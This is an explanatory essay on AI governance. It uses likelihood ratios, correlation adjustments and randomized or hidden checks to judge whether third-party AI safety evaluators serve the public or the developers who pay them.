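Two hypothetical evaluators have each reviewed five of a developer's safety claims. Evaluator A takes no money from developers, can publish freely and has never disagreed with the developer. Evaluator B is paid by the developer but has publicly disputed three of the five claims, each time on a point that a release depended on.

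Suppose 60 percent of evaluators that serve the public have terms as good as A's, compared with 40 percent of those that serve developers. Suppose also that evaluators serving the public dispute a claim of this importance 20 percent of the time, and those serving developers 5 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 for good terms and 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 for poor terms. It is 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 for each dispute and 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84 for each agreement.

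| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Five reviews | 0.84⁵ = 0.42 | 4³ × 0.84² = 45 |
| Combined ratio | 0.64 | 30 |
| Probability that it serves the public, starting from 50% | 39% | 97% |

The evidence of independence is much stronger for B than for A, even though B takes the developer's money. B gave something up by disagreeing three times, which a captive evaluator would rarely do, while good terms like A's are common among captive evaluators too.

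These probabilities depend on assumed rates that nobody has measured, so it helps to see how they change under other assumptions. If developers have learned to tolerate staged disagreements, captive evaluators might dispute 10 percent of claims instead of 5. B's probability then falls to 81 percent, and A's rises to 45 percent. If instead developers' claims are mostly sound, so that an honest evaluator would dispute only 10 percent of them, B's probability falls to 83 percent and A's rises to 53 percent. B's probability stays above A's in both cases, but A's doesn't support much of a conclusion under any of these assumptions, including the original ones.

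### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, meaning that once we know whom an evaluator serves, knowing one signal doesn't help us predict another. Many of the indicators are not independent. For example, METR's November dispute with Anthropic over its warning threshold could count as both an adverse finding and a divergence. If each has a ratio of 4, counting the dispute twice gives a ratio of 16 and raises an even chance to 94 percent, while counting it once raises it to 80 percent.

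Accounting researchers had the same problem. Total accruals lost most of their predictive power once Rajgopal and colleagues added the other proxies, presumably because those proxies already contained much of the same information.

The terms of an engagement overlap even more, because one set of lawyers usually negotiates them together. An evaluator that refuses payment is also likely to insist on control over its text, list its redactions and follow AEF-1. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey research for how many independent opinions a group of similar reviewers is worth:

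effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of reviewers is equivalent to at most two independent ones. The formula has been applied to AI systems that audit other AI systems, in work that cites a study where nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes.

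The formula can serve as a rough guide for indicators. Suppose an evaluator has five good contract terms, each with a ratio of 1.5. If the terms were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.5⁵ = 7.6, which turns an even chance into 88 percent. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as only 5 ÷ 3 = 1.7 independent signals. The combined ratio is then 1.5^1.7, or about 2, which raises an even chance to only 66 percent.

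There are too few evaluators for outsiders to measure these correlations, so it is simpler to group the indicators by source. The three sources are the contract, the evaluator's published conclusions, and the developer's later treatment of the evaluator. Within the published conclusions, each dispute should count once, however many indicators it affects.

The contract needs a different rule. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit by its weakest part, so good evidence can't make up for the client controlling the auditor. That suits contract terms, because a developer's veto over the report cancels the benefit of the evaluator refusing payment. Applying the same rule across the groups would fail evaluator B for taking money, whatever it had published, and so ignore the best evidence about it.

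### Who could keep the record

Somebody has to save the reports, grade the findings and publish the result every year, and everyone who might do it has some interest in the outcome.

Journalists have already uncovered contract terms that neither side published, as Reuters did in October. But because conflict makes news, they are likely to report disputes and leave out the uneventful engagements needed to work out how common disputes are. Some of their publishers also have dealings with OpenAI, either licensing articles to it or suing it.

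**Academics** are better placed to apply fixed rules and grade findings without knowing the evaluator's name. But many rely on developers for computing or on the same philanthropists who pay for evaluators, and their students may want jobs with developers or evaluators. Auditing research has similar ties, as the professorship named after Ernst & Young shows.

**A regulator** could demand contracts and unpublished reports, which no one else can. But UK AISI and CAISI test models themselves, so in this role they would be judging their own work and that of organisations they cooperate with. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a body overseeing evaluators should not conduct evaluations, and that it may be wise to protect it from political shifts. The upheaval at the PCAOB illustrates the political risk. California's agency will take advice on its criteria from working groups that must include engineers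 from AI companies.

An evaluators' association such as the AI Evaluator Forum knows the contracts best, but its members all have an interest in protecting the profession's reputation. American audit firms reviewed one another's work until Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002.

Brundage and colleagues recommend both a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" and public assessments of auditors' quality, with AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers paying for the assessments. The authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce, Epoch AI and AVERI, whose own work the assessments would cover. They deserve credit for calling for scrutiny of their own employers, but other people should decide how the scoring works. If AI companies paid for the assessments, they would gain influence over the people judging the evaluators, which would recreate the original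 problem one level up.

The best of these options for now is probably a university group whose funders support neither developers nor evaluators. Such funders may be hard to find, because few donors are interested in AI safety and many of those already support an evaluator. The group could add the regulator's data as laws make it available. To limit the effect of its own biases, it could publish every saved document and every grade, so that a journalist or an evaluator that disputes its grade could redo the calculation with other weights.

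Regulators may not share enough information for this. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the public a short statement on each evaluation, and giving standards bodies and policymakers anonymized trends in evaluators' performance. Researchers would then need confidential data, as Aobdia did, to learn whose work inspectors had found deficient.

### Would evaluators game the score?

One objection is that publishing a score would change what it measures. Once donors and governments chose evaluators by their scores, evaluators would write more adverse findings, stage more disagreements and publish more tiny null results. As captive evaluators learned to produce these signals, the likelihood ratios would drift towards 1. Evaluator B's fall from 97 to 81 percent when captive evaluators doubled their rate of disagreement is a small example.

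It helps to give the most weight to signals that are hard to fake. If an evaluator raises its score by publicly disputing a claim before a release, with evidence that others can check, it has done what the public wanted, whatever its motive.

For signals that are easier to produce, the record-keeper can make it hard for evaluators to know which ones will count. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review engagements that have serious consequences, engagements that draw credible complaints, and some chosen at random. Random selection would keep evaluators from saving their effort for the engagements they expect someone to check.

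A score could work the same way. Suppose the record-keeper publishes a list of ten possible checks and draws three at random after the year has ended. There are 120 possible draws, so an evaluator that had made its record look good on three checks would have a 1 in 120 chance that those three were drawn. If it had prepared for seven, the chance that all three drawn were among them would be 35 in 120, or 29 percent.

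Hidden tests would be stronger still. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, which add simulated cases to routine work without telling the staff. For AI, an overseer might have a developer include a model with faults the overseer already knows about.

Suppose the model has five such faults. An honest evaluator that finds 90 percent of faults and reports them all would report at least four of the five 92 percent of the time. A captive evaluator that finds just as many but reports only 30 percent of them would report at least four 2 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio for reporting four or more is about 44, nearly as high as the ratio from evaluator B's five reviews. An honest evaluator with little skill would also fail, but the overseer could read its working files to see whether it had found faults that it didn't report. The test depends on the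 developer keeping the faults secret, and a developer that wanted its evaluator to pass could reveal them.

A record-keeper that keeps its checks secret could change them at will to favour its friends, and evaluators would have no way to contest a bad score. Publishing the full list of checks in advance, drawing the ones to use by lot in front of witnesses and releasing the data afterwards would remove most of that freedom. Changing checks also makes it difficult to compare one year with the next. The record-keeper could repeat two or three every year to show trends, and choose ones that are hard to fake, since evaluators would know to prepare for them.
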